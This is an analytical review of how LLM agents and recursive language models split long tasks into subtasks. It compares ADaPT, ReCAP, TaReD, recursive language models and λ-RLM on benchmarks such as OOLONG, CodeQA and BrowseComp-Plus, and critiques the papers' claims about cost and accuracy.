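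The better choice depends partly on how much compute each approach uses. Suppose a direct attempt uses *c* units of compute and succeeds with probability *p*, while solving the task by splitting it uses *s* units. Trying first uses *c* + (1 − *p*) × *s* on average, and splitting straight away uses *s*, so trying first uses less when *p* is greater than *c*/*s*. If splitting uses four times as much compute as a direct attempt, trying first saves compute on average when the attempt succeeds more than a quarter of the time. On TextCraft recipes of depth 3, ReAct succeeded 1.8% of the time, so a direct attempt would almost always be wasted.

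This calculation assumes that the verdict is accurate and that a failed attempt leaves the environment unchanged, but both assumptions may be false. A failed attempt in TextCraft can leave useful ingredients in the inventory, and a failed shopping attempt can end with the wrong item bought.

In *ReCAP* (2025), the model writes a list of subtasks, attempts only the first, and then revises the rest of the list whether that subtask succeeded or failed. The model can therefore respond to what it learned from a success, which ADaPT's controller does not allow.

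*TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines both approaches. Its planner checks before each attempt whether a task is ready for direct execution. If a subtask later fails or its result is uncertain, control returns to the parent task for repair or a new plan. On AppWorld, with matched models and budgets, the system's success rate was up to 40 points higher than those of ReAct, a plan-then-execute method and a recursive method based on ADaPT.

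This comparison is valuable because few studies directly test as-needed splitting on recent models, but it doesn't show that deciding first is better. Mao and colleagues also arrange the tools into a hierarchy, which the agent searches as it plans. That could help it find the right tool even if the rule for when to split made no difference. The 40-point gap is also the largest they found, and the gap to the ADaPT-style baseline may be smaller.

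### Planning first or one step at a time?

In *Select-Then-Decompose*, Liu and colleagues compare ReAct, which chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, with methods that write a whole plan before starting. They don't test ADaPT, and their survey wrongly lists it among methods that do everything in a single model call. All the methods tested use GPT-4o-mini. Each cell below gives the score, followed by the average number of tokens per problem.

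| Task | Chain-of-thought, one call | ReAct | Plan as a list | Plan as a graph | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 93.2 / 396 | 91.7 / 2,700 | 92.3 / 2,443 | 90.7 / 1,943 | 93.6 / 517 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 50.7 / 890 | 44.8 / 5,866 | 52.1 / 10,521 | 48.1 / 4,330 | 52.4 / 2,560 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 86.3 / 725 | 90.1 / 3,422 | 83.2 / 7,887 | 84.0 / 3,857 | 88.6 / 846 |
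| Story with 5 trivia answers | 49.8 / 591 | 62.0 / 3,552 | 62.8 / 8,630 | 64.6 / 3,432 | 59.2 / 2,903 |
| Story with 10 trivia answers | 51.2 / 816 | 63.0 / 4,966 | 54.2 / 18,784 | 64.1 / 6,596 | 55.7 / 1,462 |
| Questions on several texts (HotpotQA) | 63.0 / 1,467 | 53.5 / 5,181 | 63.2 / 8,255 | 65.5 / 6,600 | 65.3 / 1,640 |

Neither planning in advance nor planning step by step is best on every task. ReAct is best at coding and worst on HotpotQA, where it does worse than asking for the answer directly (60.5). On the stories, ReAct and the graph-shaped plan are close, while the list-shaped plan falls ten points behind on the longer version and uses nearly three times as many tokens as the graph. The shape of the plan mattered more on this task than whether the model wrote it in advance.

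These experiments also leave out the main advantage of working one step at a time: the model can react to new information from outside. Liu and colleagues gave the methods no tools, so in their ReAct prompt the model writes the "result" of each subtask itself and never runs its code to see whether it works. ReAct's lead in coding is also fragile, because chain-of-thought scored higher on a separate set of open-ended coding questions.

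On MATH, the list-shaped plan scored 1.4 points higher than chain-of-thought but used almost twelve times as many tokens. Splitting the work into separate calls produced a large gain only on the story tasks.

Liu and colleagues therefore built a selector that chooses among the methods for each problem. A model reads a description of each method and the kind of task it suits, then picks one. After the chosen method runs, the model rates its confidence in the answer from 0 to 1. If the rating is below 0.7, the controller tries another method, up to three attempts in total. Like ADaPT, the system uses the model's own assessment to decide whether to try again.

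The selector mainly saves tokens. On HumanEval it came within two points of ReAct with a quarter of the tokens, and its leads on the two maths tests are smaller than the variation between runs. On the stories it scored five to eight points below the graph-shaped plan because it too often chose a method that used fewer tokens. About 85% of its final answers came from methods that use a single call, so for most of these problems the best decision was not to split the work across calls.

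The confidence check seems to help a little. Without it, accuracy on HumanEval fell from 88.6% to 86.0%. Liu and colleagues wrote the selector's prompt using what they had learned from the same benchmarks, which inflates its results on them. On DROP, which they hadn't used to write the prompt, the selector scored 74.3%, between chain-of-thought at 72.4% and the list-shaped plan at 75.3%.

Another of their experiments suggests that the quality of the split isn't usually what limits performance. They paired planners and executors of different sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on MATH problems. A larger executor improved accuracy much more than a larger planner did.

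*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about planning problems that take 2 to 30 actions. Across four models, no prompting strategy or agent design was reliably better than the others, and the most expensive ones cost up to 20 to 30 times more without raising average success. Most attempts failed, usually because the model chose an action that wasn't possible at that point. The agents also rarely recognised unsolvable problems, even though their instructions warned that some had no solution. As-needed splitting handles unsolvable problems badly, because the controller keeps splitting the task until it reaches the depth limit, even when the executor correctly reports failure.

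## What does a recursive language model gain by writing its own splits?

ADaPT splits tasks that consist of actions, such as finding a mug and cleaning it. Zhang and colleagues built the recursive language model for inputs too long for a model to handle well in one call. The recursive model splits the input by writing code, so it can combine the results by any rule, whereas ADaPT's planner can only pick AND or OR.

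A language model's answers get worse as its prompt gets longer, even when the prompt fits in the context window, a problem researchers call context rot. Zhang and colleagues measured it in GPT-5 on three tasks, with inputs from about 8,000 tokens to a million. In S-NIAH (single needle in a haystack), the model has to find one phrase or number in unrelated text, and GPT-5 did well even on long inputs. In OOLONG, it has to work out totals over a long list of unlabelled items, so almost every line affects the answer. In OOLONG-Pairs, it has to find every pair of users in such a list who meet some condition. GPT-5's performance on these two tasks declined at much shorter input lengths. It scored 44% on OOLONG at 131,000 tokens, less than half its context window, and 0.1% on OOLONG-Pairs at 32,000.

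### How the loop works

The controller handles a task as follows:

1. It stores the whole prompt as a variable in a REPL and adds a function that makes subcalls.
2. It tells the model how long the prompt is, shows a short opening passage and explains how to get at the rest.
3. The model writes code, and the REPL runs it. The code can print part of the prompt, search it, cut it up or make subcalls.
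4. The controller adds the code to the model's history, with a shortened copy of anything the code printed.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the code puts a value in a variable named Final. The controller returns that value as the answer.

The shortening in step 4 forces the model to keep long text in variables instead of in its own context window. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, GPT-5's window has room for about 136 turns, but a single turn can start thousands of subcalls.

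A developer sets the maximum recursion depth. At depth 0, the model has the REPL but can't make subcalls. At depth 1, the subcalls are ordinary model calls, so nothing is recursive. At depths 2 and 3, a subcall can open a REPL of its own, and the model chooses for each subtask whether an ordinary call is enough.

### How it differs from an agent with a subcall tool

Many agents can run code and delegate work. Zhang and colleagues compare their recursive language model with an agent of this kind and argue that the agent falls short in where it keeps the prompt, how it returns an answer and how it makes subcalls.

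An ordinary agent starts with the whole prompt in its context window and has to summarise or drop text once the window is full. A recursive language model has only the name of a variable containing the prompt, so it can send one slice of a ten-million-token input to a subcall without reading or copying the slice itself.

The ordinary agent also writes out its final answer, so the answer can't be longer than its context window allows. A recursive language model can build a long answer in a variable and return it without rereading it.

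Zhang and colleagues think the most important difference between a recursive language model and an ordinary agent is probably how they make subcalls. An ordinary agent has to write each request as text, so sending 3,000 questions to 3,000 subcalls means writing 3,000 requests. A recursive language model can do the same with a loop of a few lines, so the number of subcalls can grow with the length of the input, or even with its square, while the code stays short.

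This difference is shrinking. Lumer and Paul (2026) point out in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* that commercial coding agents have begun to write code that launches many subagents.

### A run that lost its own answer

In one of the runs that Zhang and colleagues present, the method works and then fails. Qwen3-Coder, a large open model, received an OOLONG-Pairs list of 787 questions, each with a date and a user number. It had to list every pair of users who had each asked at least one question whose answer is an abbreviation or a description.

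The model printed the start of the list, split it into lines and looked at the format. It then wrote a function that uses a subcall to sort questions into the six categories, and ran it on eight batches of up to 100 lines, which took 77 seconds. Ordinary code then grouped the labels by user, found 131 users who qualified, and paired them up in two milliseconds. The code stored all 8,515 pairs in a variable.

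If the subcalls had labelled the questions correctly, the task was finished. The model tried to return the variable, but the attempt didn't register. It checked its pairs, printed some statistics, and started again with new subcalls. It repeated this about five times. When it finally had to answer, it wrote out an answer itself instead of returning the variable. That answer was wrong, and the run cost $1.12.

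The algorithm as written returns only what is in the variable, but the program that Zhang and colleagues tested also accepts an answer that the model types. They suspect the failure arose because they hadn't tuned the prompt for Qwen3-Coder and nobody had trained it to work this way. Prime Intellect (2026), a company that trains open models, built its own version, in which the model can answer only by filling in a variable and marking it as ready (*Recursive Language Models: the paradigm of 2026*).

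In this OOLONG-Pairs run, the subcalls only had to label 787 questions once each, and code handled the pairs almost instantly. The work that needs a language model therefore grows in proportion to the list, as it does in OOLONG, although Zhang and colleagues say the task's processing grows with the square of the input because the answer depends on pairs.

The length of the answer is itself a serious obstacle for a model without code, since writing out 8,515 pairs at ten tokens each takes about 85,000 tokens. GPT-5's score of 0.1% may therefore be due as much to the answer's length as to context rot.

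### The benchmark scores

The main experiment uses two benchmarks besides OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about a code repository, and each answer depends on a fixed number of the repository's files. BrowseComp-Plus questions require combining facts from several documents. Each question comes with 1,000 documents, which include the ones that hold the answer and total 6 to 11 million tokens.

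Zhang and colleagues compare the recursive language model with several general-purpose systems. CodeAct writes code but has the input in its context window. The compaction agent reads until its window is full, summarises what it has read, and carries on. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent, tested with the input either in its prompt or in a file. The scores below are percentages from the May 2026 version of the paper. Each cell gives the GPT-5 score first and the Qwen3-Coder score second.

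| System | CodeQA (50 questions) | BrowseComp-Plus (150) | OOLONG (50) | OOLONG-Pairs (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 24 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 44 / 36 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| CodeAct with subcalls | 24 / 26 | 0 / 0 | 40 / 32 | 28.4 / 0.1 |
| Compaction agent | 58 / 50 | 70.5 / 38 | 46 / 44.1 | 0.1 / 0.3 |
| OpenCode, input in prompt | 18 / 12 | 0 / 0 | 32 / 36 | 3.1 / 0 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64 / 40 | 94 / 58 | 52 / 24 | 4.8 / 2.1 |
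| Recursive model, depth 0 | 58 / 66 | 88 / 46 | 36 / 43.5 | 43.9 / 17.3 |
| Recursive model, depth 1 | 62 / 56 | 91.3 / 44.7 | 56 / 48 | 58 / 23.1 |
| Recursive model, depth 2 | 66 / 54 | 92 / 68 | 56.5 / 26 | 65.5 / 19 |
| Recursive model, depth 3 | 58 / 44 | 92 / 68.7 | 58 / 32 | 76 / 21.1 |

(The zeros on BrowseComp-Plus, and the low scores on CodeQA, come from systems whose window was too small for the input. Guessing on CodeQA would score about 25%. OOLONG-Pairs uses an F1 score, which penalises both missing and wrong pairs.)

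The recursive language model did far better than the model alone on every benchmark, but its results were much closer to OpenCode's. With its input in a file, OpenCode beat the depth-1 recursive language model on BrowseComp-Plus with both GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder, and on CodeQA with GPT-5. The GPT-5 margins were one question on CodeQA and about four on BrowseComp-Plus, so the two systems were effectively level on those benchmarks with that model. On OOLONG with GPT-5, the depth-1 system led by only two questions. Its only very large lead over OpenCode was on OOLONG-Pairs.

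The paper's abstract gives a different impression. It reports a median improvement with GPT-5 of 26% over the compaction agent and 13% over Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These improvements are relative, not in percentage points, and Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.1 rather than GPT-5. The abstract gives no figure for OpenCode, but the same calculation gives a median lead of about 2% over OpenCode with its input in a file.

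The experiment doesn't give the systems equal budgets. On OOLONG, the depth-1 system with GPT-5 cost $0.43 per question on average, compared with $0.14 for GPT-5 alone and $0.85 for CodeAct with subcalls. Zhang and colleagues give no costs for OpenCode, the strongest competing system.

Going beyond depth 1 clearly helped GPT-5 only on OOLONG-Pairs, where its score rose from 58% to 76%. The rise on OOLONG from depth 1 to depth 3 amounts to one question, and the CodeQA score rose and then fell. The OOLONG-Pairs result is based on only 20 questions, and the scoring may exaggerate the gain because one misclassified user makes every pair that includes that user wrong. A run that finds 90% of the right users finds only about 81% of the right pairs, so a modest improvement in labelling could raise the score a lot.

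With Qwen3-Coder, the OOLONG score fell from 48% to 26% and then recovered to 32% as recursion depth increased, while the CodeQA score fell at every step. Zhang and colleagues attribute the declines to syntax errors. Qwen3-Coder writes broken code more often than GPT-5, and at greater depth the subcalls write code too, which creates more chances for errors. But this explanation doesn't account for the result on BrowseComp-Plus, where the same model gained 23 points from depth 1 to depth 2. *Think, But Don't Overthink*, a 2026 reproduction with two other open models, also found that deeper recursion made results worse.

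### Which part of the design helps?

A recursive language model differs from a plain model in three ways: the input is stored outside the context window, the model writes code, and the code can make subcalls. Any of these could explain the gains, but only the last two are closely related to how the model splits the task.

The clearest evidence on keeping the input outside the context window comes from OpenCode, which was tested in two versions that differ only in where the input is. With GPT-5, moving the input from the prompt to a file raised the score on CodeQA from 18% to 64%, on BrowseComp-Plus from 0 to 94%, and on OOLONG from 32% to 52%. Claude Code also improved on all three benchmarks. For CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, this change accounts for nearly all of the difference between a plain model and a recursive one. Many of these inputs don't fit in the window, so any system that can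 search a file has a large advantage.

Moving the input to a file can also lower accuracy. Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score in OpenCode fell from 36% to 24%. A model with the list in its window reads every line, even if it reads them badly. When the list is in a file, the model can search for keywords instead, which doesn't work when the categories are unlabelled. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) describes the same problem on a version of OOLONG built from transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games. When a transcript is too long for one agent's window, the agent has to rely on text patterns or read only parts of it, while subagents can read all of it in chunks.

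Code is useful when a task involves counting, matching or producing a long output. On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 scored 0.1% alone and 24.7% using CodeAct with a search tool, even though CodeAct still kept the list in the model's context window. In Prime Intellect's tests with GPT-5-mini, the recursive language model made no subcalls on a version of OOLONG's synthetic lists in which each item already has its category label. It counted the labels with text patterns and got perfect scores at every length.

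Subcalls become important when a model has to read and judge each line before code can count anything. On the unlabelled OOLONG lists, GPT-5 alone scored 44% with the list in its context window. Moving the list into a REPL without subcalls lowered the score to 36%, and adding subcalls raised it to 56%.

Lumer and Paul report a similar gain on a broader set of 199 synthetic OOLONG questions, with inputs of up to 4 million tokens. They compared Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can already use files and code, with a similar agent that can also launch subagents from a script. With GPT-5 in both systems, accuracy rose from 71.75% to 81.36%. They credit the whole gain to the software around the model, since the model is the same. However, the Codex score is an earlier published result, and launching many subagents probably uses more computation.

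The experiment without subcalls is also flawed, because Zhang and colleagues had to replace the usual prompt, which recommends querying a model on each chunk. The new prompt includes a worked example of keyword search, which is a poor method for OOLONG. Some of the 20-point gain from subcalls may therefore come from not having that example in the prompt.

### Can repeated runs replace subcalls?

In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) argue that recursion isn't the main reason recursive language models work. They propose self-reflective program search, which runs the same task several times and picks the most trustworthy result.

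The model writes eight programs for the same question, and they run in parallel. The controller keeps the programs that gave the most common answer, then ranks them, preferring runs in which the model reported more confidence at each step and wrote less text. This ranking can change the result only when two or more answers tie for most common. Otherwise, the remaining programs all give the same answer, and the method is equivalent to a majority vote.

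Alizadeh and colleagues tested it with and without subcalls, and reran the ordinary recursive language model. That gives three measurements of what subcalls add. Each cell in the table shows the score in percent without subcalls, then with them.

| Task and model | Original experiment, one run | Replication, one run | Replication, eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA, GPT-5 | 58 / 62 | 65.2 / 59.5 | 74.1 / 68.9 |
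| CodeQA, Qwen3-Coder | 66 / 56 | 53.8 / 59.8 | 59.0 / 64.9 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 | 88 / 91.3 | 89.7 / 86.0 | 94.6 / 92.4 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-Coder | 46 / 44.7 | 36.3 / 37.1 | 50.1 / 59.7 |
| OOLONG, GPT-5 | 36 / 56 | 50.5 / 53.0 | 60.7 / 65.5 |
| OOLONG, Qwen3-Coder | 43.5 / 48 | 39.1 / 45.7 | 45.9 / 51.8 |

The case against recursion is based on a comparison of eight runs without subcalls to one run with them. With GPT-5, the eight runs scored higher on CodeQA (74.1% to 59.5%), BrowseComp-Plus (94.6% to 86.0%) and OOLONG (60.7% to 53.0%). With Qwen3-Coder, they scored 13 points higher on BrowseComp-Plus and tied on the other two.

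This comparison matches running time but not computation. Eight parallel runs take little longer than one, but they use about eight times as many tokens as a single run without subcalls. The comparison shows that extra runs can be a better use of time than subcalls, but it can't show which is the better use of tokens, or of money for a developer who pays by the token.

In a fairer comparison of eight runs with eight runs, subcalls still helped on OOLONG, by about five points with GPT-5 and six with Qwen3-Coder. OOLONG is the only benchmark on which subcalls helped in every column of the table. For both models, the original experiment and the replication found opposite effects of subcalls on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus. Since CodeQA has only 50 questions and most of the differences are small, the safest reading is that subcalls make little consistent difference on tasks that mainly involve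 finding the right passage.

The replication also found a smaller effect on OOLONG. Subcalls added 20 points with GPT-5 in the original experiment, but 2.5 in the replication, which was a single run. Most of the difference comes from the version without subcalls, which scored 36% in the original and 50.5% in the replication. Some of that difference may be because Alizadeh and colleagues used a model to judge the answers, but chance could also explain much of it.

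Their conclusion that recursion adds little is well supported for search tasks but less so for OOLONG. They didn't test it on OOLONG-Pairs, where Zhang and colleagues found the most consistent gains from deeper recursion. OOLONG also doesn't fit their description of all the original benchmarks as largely search-oriented. They explain in their own appendix that it was designed to require processing much of the input instead of finding a few relevant lines.

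To cover a wider range of tasks, Alizadeh and colleagues ran the full LongBench-v2 benchmark, from which CodeQA is taken. The recursive language model helped more with code and structured data than with long documents and dialogue histories. Code repositories are already divided into files, so a program can split them sensibly. Evidence in a long conversation may be spread across many passages that make sense only together, and splitting the conversation into chunks can separate them.

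Alizadeh and colleagues found that the recursive language model often scored lower than the model alone on inputs below 131,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues report that it beat GPT-5 on all inputs longer than about 16,000 tokens. Both findings could be right if most of the losses came from very short inputs, but it remains unclear how long an input must be before splitting helps.

Prime Intellect's tests also suggest that the method hurts performance when the input is manageable. On a random sample of 50 unlabelled synthetic OOLONG prompts, GPT-5-mini did worse as a recursive language model than alone, though the recursive version did much better on the real game transcripts. On maths problems, the recursive version did worse than the plain model with the same Python tools, so the recursive setup itself seems to have hurt performance. Prime Intellect expects training to fix this.

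### The missing fixed recipe

None of these experiments shows whether the model's own split beats one a developer wrote. The benchmark table includes no system that cuts the input into equal pieces, runs the same instruction on each and combines the results in code.

The compaction agent comes closest to a fixed recipe, because a developer decided when it should stop reading and summarise. It is a poor stand-in for one on OOLONG, though, because summaries lose the details needed for counting. With GPT-5 it probably never summarised anything on this task, since the list fills less than half of the context window. Its average cost of $0.13 per question, almost the same as for GPT-5 alone, is consistent with this. Even so, the compaction agent with Qwen3-Coder came within four points of the depth-1 recursive language model on OOLONG.

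The 30-batch recipe for the 3,000 questions would need only a small change to serve as this baseline on OOLONG. Each subcall would return a category for every line instead of six counts, and the controller would store the categories in a table with the dates and user numbers. All the questions about the list require this table and differ only in the last step, for which the model could write a short query. The same recipe would work for OOLONG-Pairs, whose 20 questions use the same six categories with different conditions.

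A recursive language model often splits a task much as a fixed recipe would. Zhang and colleagues note that GPT-5 makes roughly ten subcalls on an OOLONG question, the same number a developer would get by dividing the list into ten batches. A fixed recipe might match GPT-5's score, or beat it by never skipping a batch or losing a finished answer. Qwen3-Coder made both mistakes in its runs.

A few later papers include parts of the missing comparison. *DISCO* (2026) tests a recursive language model alongside two fixed recipes, LLM×MapReduce and Chain-of-Agents, which cut the input into fixed-size chunks. The recursive language model did not work properly with the small models it used, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Zhang and colleagues had the same trouble with Qwen3-8B until they trained it for the task. A loss to a fixed recipe in these conditions therefore reflects a small model's coding ability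 more than its choice of split.

In *LCM* (2026), ordinary software runs the loop instead of the model. The model names a file, an instruction and an output format, and the software applies the instruction to every item, so none is missed. The evaluation on OOLONG compares this design with Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the main model in both and the cheaper Haiku 4.5 for small subtasks. The two systems are well matched, but neither is a recursive language model. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (2026) goes further and fixes the recursion before the run starts.

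Choosing splits at run time is more likely to show an advantage on BrowseComp-Plus. Zhang and colleagues estimate that reading every document with GPT-5-mini would cost $1.50 to $2.75 per question, while their depth-1 system averaged $0.99. The system saves money by skipping most of the documents, and which ones it can skip depends on the question.

In one run, the question described a town festival named after a vegetable stew and asked who had won its beauty pageant. GPT-5 guessed from its own knowledge that the stew might be a Filipino dish, and searched the 1,000 documents for several dish and place names. One search led to an article about the festival. A subcall on that article found the winner, and two more confirmed the name. The run cost about eight cents.

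A developer couldn't have written those search terms in advance. But the model benefited from choosing what to read, not from choosing how to divide it, and OpenCode did equally well on this benchmark by searching files.

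## Can a fixed recursion match one that the model writes?

λ-RLM, the system mentioned above that fixes its recursion before a run starts, is the closest thing so far to the missing fixed recipe. (The name refers to lambda calculus, a formal notation for building programs out of functions.) Like a recursive language model, it keeps the input in a REPL, outside the context window. But the model doesn't write any code. Ordinary software cuts up the input and combines the results, and the model only reads the pieces.

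*λ-RLM*, whose code is on GitHub under lambda-calculus-LLM, beat an ordinary recursive language model in 29 of 36 reported comparisons. Weak models gained most, while strong models did about equally well with either method on three of the four tasks. Some of the published figures contradict each other or are hard to reconcile with the algorithm as printed, so the gain for weak models is believable but its size is uncertain.

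### How λ-RLM divides a task

The controller works as follows:

1. It stores the input in the REPL and loads a library of small functions written in advance, such as one that splits text and one that adds up counts.
2. It shows the model the length of the input and a short opening passage. The model picks one of six task types from a menu.
3. If the input fits in the model's context window, the controller sends all of it to the model in one call and returns the reply.
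4. Otherwise, it looks up the plan for that task type. A formula sets how many pieces to cut the input into and how short a piece must be before the model reads it.
5. It runs the plan once, cutting again any piece that is still too long.

| Task type | Plan |
|---|---|
| Search | Preview each piece, drop the irrelevant ones, have the model read the rest, keep the best answer |
| Classify | Have the model label the items in each piece, join the lists |
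| Aggregate | Have the model count within each piece, add the counts in code |
| Pairwise | Have the model label the items, select those that meet a condition, pair them in code |
| Summarise | Have the model summarise each piece, then have it merge the summaries |
| Multi-hop (combining facts from several documents) | Preview each document, drop the irrelevant ones, have the model extract evidence from the rest and then write an answer |

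The model's only planning decision is the task type, which determines how the results are combined. The controller calculates the rest or looks it up. In effect, λ-RLM has six fixed recipes, and the model chooses among them.

For the file of 3,000 questions, the right choice is "aggregate". λ-RLM would then do almost the same thing as the 30-batch recipe, with a formula setting the batch size. However, the file has 120,000 tokens, so under step 3 a model with a 128,000-token window would receive the whole file in one call, which is the direct method and works badly on such lists. The developers cite context rot as a reason for splitting, but their rule splits the input only when it doesn't fit in the window.

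The search plan can also miss the answer, because its preview covers at most about the first tenth of each piece. A phrase hidden at a random place would appear in the preview about one time in ten, so a filter that keeps only pieces whose previews look relevant would usually discard the piece that holds the answer.

### Counting the calls

Because the software controls the splitting, anyone can work out the number of model calls before the run. Let *n* be the length of the input in tokens, *τ* the longest piece that the model may read, and *k* the number of pieces in each cut. The number of levels is *d* = log*ₖ*(*n*/*τ*), rounded up, and the number of calls is

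*N* = *kᵈ* + 1.

The extra call is the one that picks the task type.

For an input of 131,072 tokens with *τ* = 8,192 and *k* = 4, the first cut gives four pieces of 32,768 tokens, and cutting each of those gives sixteen pieces of 8,192. The depth is 2, and the run makes 17 calls.

Increasing the input by less than 1% can nearly quadruple the number of calls. With 132,000 tokens, each of the sixteen pieces would have 8,250 tokens, just over the limit. The controller would then cut each piece into four again and make 65 calls.

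The developers prove that every run ends as long as each model call does, because every cut makes the pieces smaller. The call count, which they describe as exact, is exact only if the controller drops no pieces and combines the results in code. The search plan can make fewer calls. If the model merges the results after every cut, the 17-call example needs one more call for each of its five cuts, or 22 in all.

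In the developers' worked example, a model with a 32,000-token window receives an OOLONG list of 131,000 tokens. The controller cuts the list into five pieces of about 26,000 tokens, the model counts the categories in each, and code adds the counts. The controller estimates beforehand that the run will cost $0.17. The run makes six calls and gets the right answer.

The developers contrast this with a run of an ordinary recursive language model that cost $1.12 and failed on "the same task". But that appears to be the failed Qwen3-Coder run described above, which used an OOLONG-Pairs question on a different list, so the two prices aren't comparable.

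The worked example has only one level of splitting. For a model with this window, five pieces are enough for any input up to about 160,000 tokens, and most of the tests used inputs of 128,000 tokens or fewer. The experiments are therefore better evidence about a flat split than about recursion.

### Results on nine models

The developers tested nine open-weight models, three each from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families, and classed them as weak, medium or strong. The strong Mistral model, Codestral, has only 22 billion parameters but specialises in code. The tasks were S-NIAH (100 items), OOLONG (50), OOLONG-Pairs (20) and CodeQA (23). Inputs ranged from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, except on CodeQA, where they reached 4.2 million. The developers ran every test twice and averaged the results.

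This comparison is in some ways fairer than those in the last section, because neither system uses a cheaper model for subcalls. Each model reads the pieces for both systems and also writes the programs in the ordinary recursive language model. The prompts are less evenly matched, since the ordinary system used prompts that Zhang and colleagues wrote for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder, while λ-RLM had a ready-made prompt for each type of task.

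The table shows average scores in percent over the four tasks. The last two columns give λ-RLM's lead over the model-written programs in percentage points, with and without OOLONG-Pairs.

| Model | Tier | Model alone | Model-written program | λ-RLM | Lead | Lead without OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Weak | 6.1 | 13.8 | 35.7 | 21.9 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weak | 6.9 | 13.3 | 33.1 | 19.8 | 17.0 |
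| Mistral-7B | Weak | 5.3 | 9.7 | 28.7 | 19.0 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Medium | 17.6 | 31.6 | 49.9 | 18.3 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Medium | 20.0 | 36.1 | 49.9 | 13.8 | 8.7 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | Medium | 16.6 | 28.1 | 45.3 | 17.2 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | Strong | 25.0 | 50.1 | 58.9 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Strong | 27.2 | 55.3 | 57.9 | 2.6 | −3.7 |
| Codestral-22B | Strong | 14.6 | 37.5 | 44.6 | 7.1 | 1.1 |

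λ-RLM won all 12 comparisons on weak models, 11 of 12 on medium ones and 6 of 12 on strong ones. The developers give the overall averages as 45.5% for λ-RLM and 26.1% for the model-written programs, a lead of 19.4 points. That doesn't match their detailed scores, which average 44.9% and 30.6%, a lead of 14.3. The number of wins is correct.

The most likely reason for the pattern is that weak models write bad code. λ-RLM's developers used Qwen3-8B without the extra training that Zhang and colleagues had given it. With λ-RLM, Qwen3-8B scored about the same as Llama-3.3-70B writing its own programs, in about a third of the time. Coding skill also mattered less with λ-RLM. Codestral outscored Mistral-7B by 28 points when both wrote their own programs, but by only 16 when both used λ-RLM.

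Extra computation probably doesn't explain λ-RLM's lead. It was faster than the ordinary recursive language model with every model on every task, by a factor of three to six depending on the task. Running time is an imperfect measure of computation because calls can run in parallel. But the ordinary system also went through 5 to 12 rounds of writing and running code, while λ-RLM ran one finished program.

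With strong models, nearly all of λ-RLM's lead comes from OOLONG-Pairs, where it scored 23 points higher, compared with an average of half a point on the other three tasks. An ordinary recursive language model can also pair the users in code. In the Qwen3-Coder run described above, the model's own program did so in two milliseconds. This contradicts the developers' explanation that λ-RLM leads because it pairs the users in code while the ordinary system has to use model calls. The ordinary system more likely loses points when labelling the questions, writing working code or returning the finished answer.

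λ-RLM may also have had help on this task. Its pairwise plan needs the condition from the question in a form that code can apply, such as "has asked at least one question about a location". The printed algorithm takes this condition as an input, and choosing from the menu doesn't produce it. If a developer translated the 20 questions by hand, λ-RLM skipped a step that the ordinary system had to do for itself.

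### Where the model's own program won

The model-written program scored higher in seven comparisons, six of them on strong models:

| Task | Model | Model-written program | λ-RLM | Developers' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH | Llama-3.1-405B | 52.4 | 49.8 | Creative text patterns |
| OOLONG | Llama-3.1-405B | 63.8 | 61.7 | Batch sizes adapted to the input |
| OOLONG | Codestral-22B | 48.2 | 45.6 | A well-written loop |
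| CodeQA | Qwen3-235B | 58.6 | 54.2 | Free movement around the repository |
| CodeQA | Llama-3.3-70B | 46.4 | 43.8 | Splitting by file |
| CodeQA | Llama-3.1-405B | 62.1 | 55.7 | Several passes, with backtracking |
| CodeQA | Codestral-22B | 49.3 | 44.8 | Cuts that respect the structure of the code |

The margins are between 2.1 and 6.4 points. CodeQA has 23 questions, so one question is worth over four points in a single run, and any one of these losses could be due to chance. The four CodeQA losses together are harder to attribute to chance, because λ-RLM lost there with all three strong models.

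The explanation for CodeQA is also plausible, because λ-RLM's plan suits that task badly. It cuts up the repository, has the model answer the question from each piece separately and keeps the best answer. If the question is how a function in one file affects another file, the two files can end up in different pieces, and then no call includes both. A model that writes its own program can find the function, trace it to the second file and send both files to the same subcall.

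For the other three tasks, λ-RLM has a plan that fits exactly: "search" for S-NIAH, "aggregate" for OOLONG and "pairwise" for OOLONG-Pairs. The CodeQA plan isn't one of the six on the menu. This fit doesn't make the comparison unfair, because a developer using fixed recipes would choose them to suit the expected tasks. But it limits the finding to task types that a developer has foreseen. λ-RLM's developers don't claim that their library is complete, and they expect others to add to it.

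They also left out BrowseComp-Plus, where the model's choices during the run seemed most useful in the original experiments. λ-RLM's multi-hop plan would have to pick out the relevant documents from a preview of their opening lines, instead of using search terms suited to the question.

### What happened when the developers removed parts

The developers also tested altered versions of λ-RLM on OOLONG with Qwen3-8B, where the full system scored 48.3% and took 62 seconds.

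| Change | Score (%) | Difference | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes its own code | 24.1 | −24.2 | 242 |
| Random number of pieces, from 2 to 100 | 31.5 | −16.8 | 89 |
| Task type always "classify" | 41.2 | −7.1 | 65 |
| The model combines the results | 43.6 | −4.7 | 108 |
| No filtering before the model reads | 46.8 | −1.5 | 74 |

The 24-point loss from letting the model write its own code is the ordinary recursive language model's result from the main experiment, so it isn't separate evidence. It also comes from a model that was among the weakest at coding in the test. On the same task, Qwen3-235B scored 12 points lower when it wrote its own program, and Llama-3.1-405B scored two points higher.

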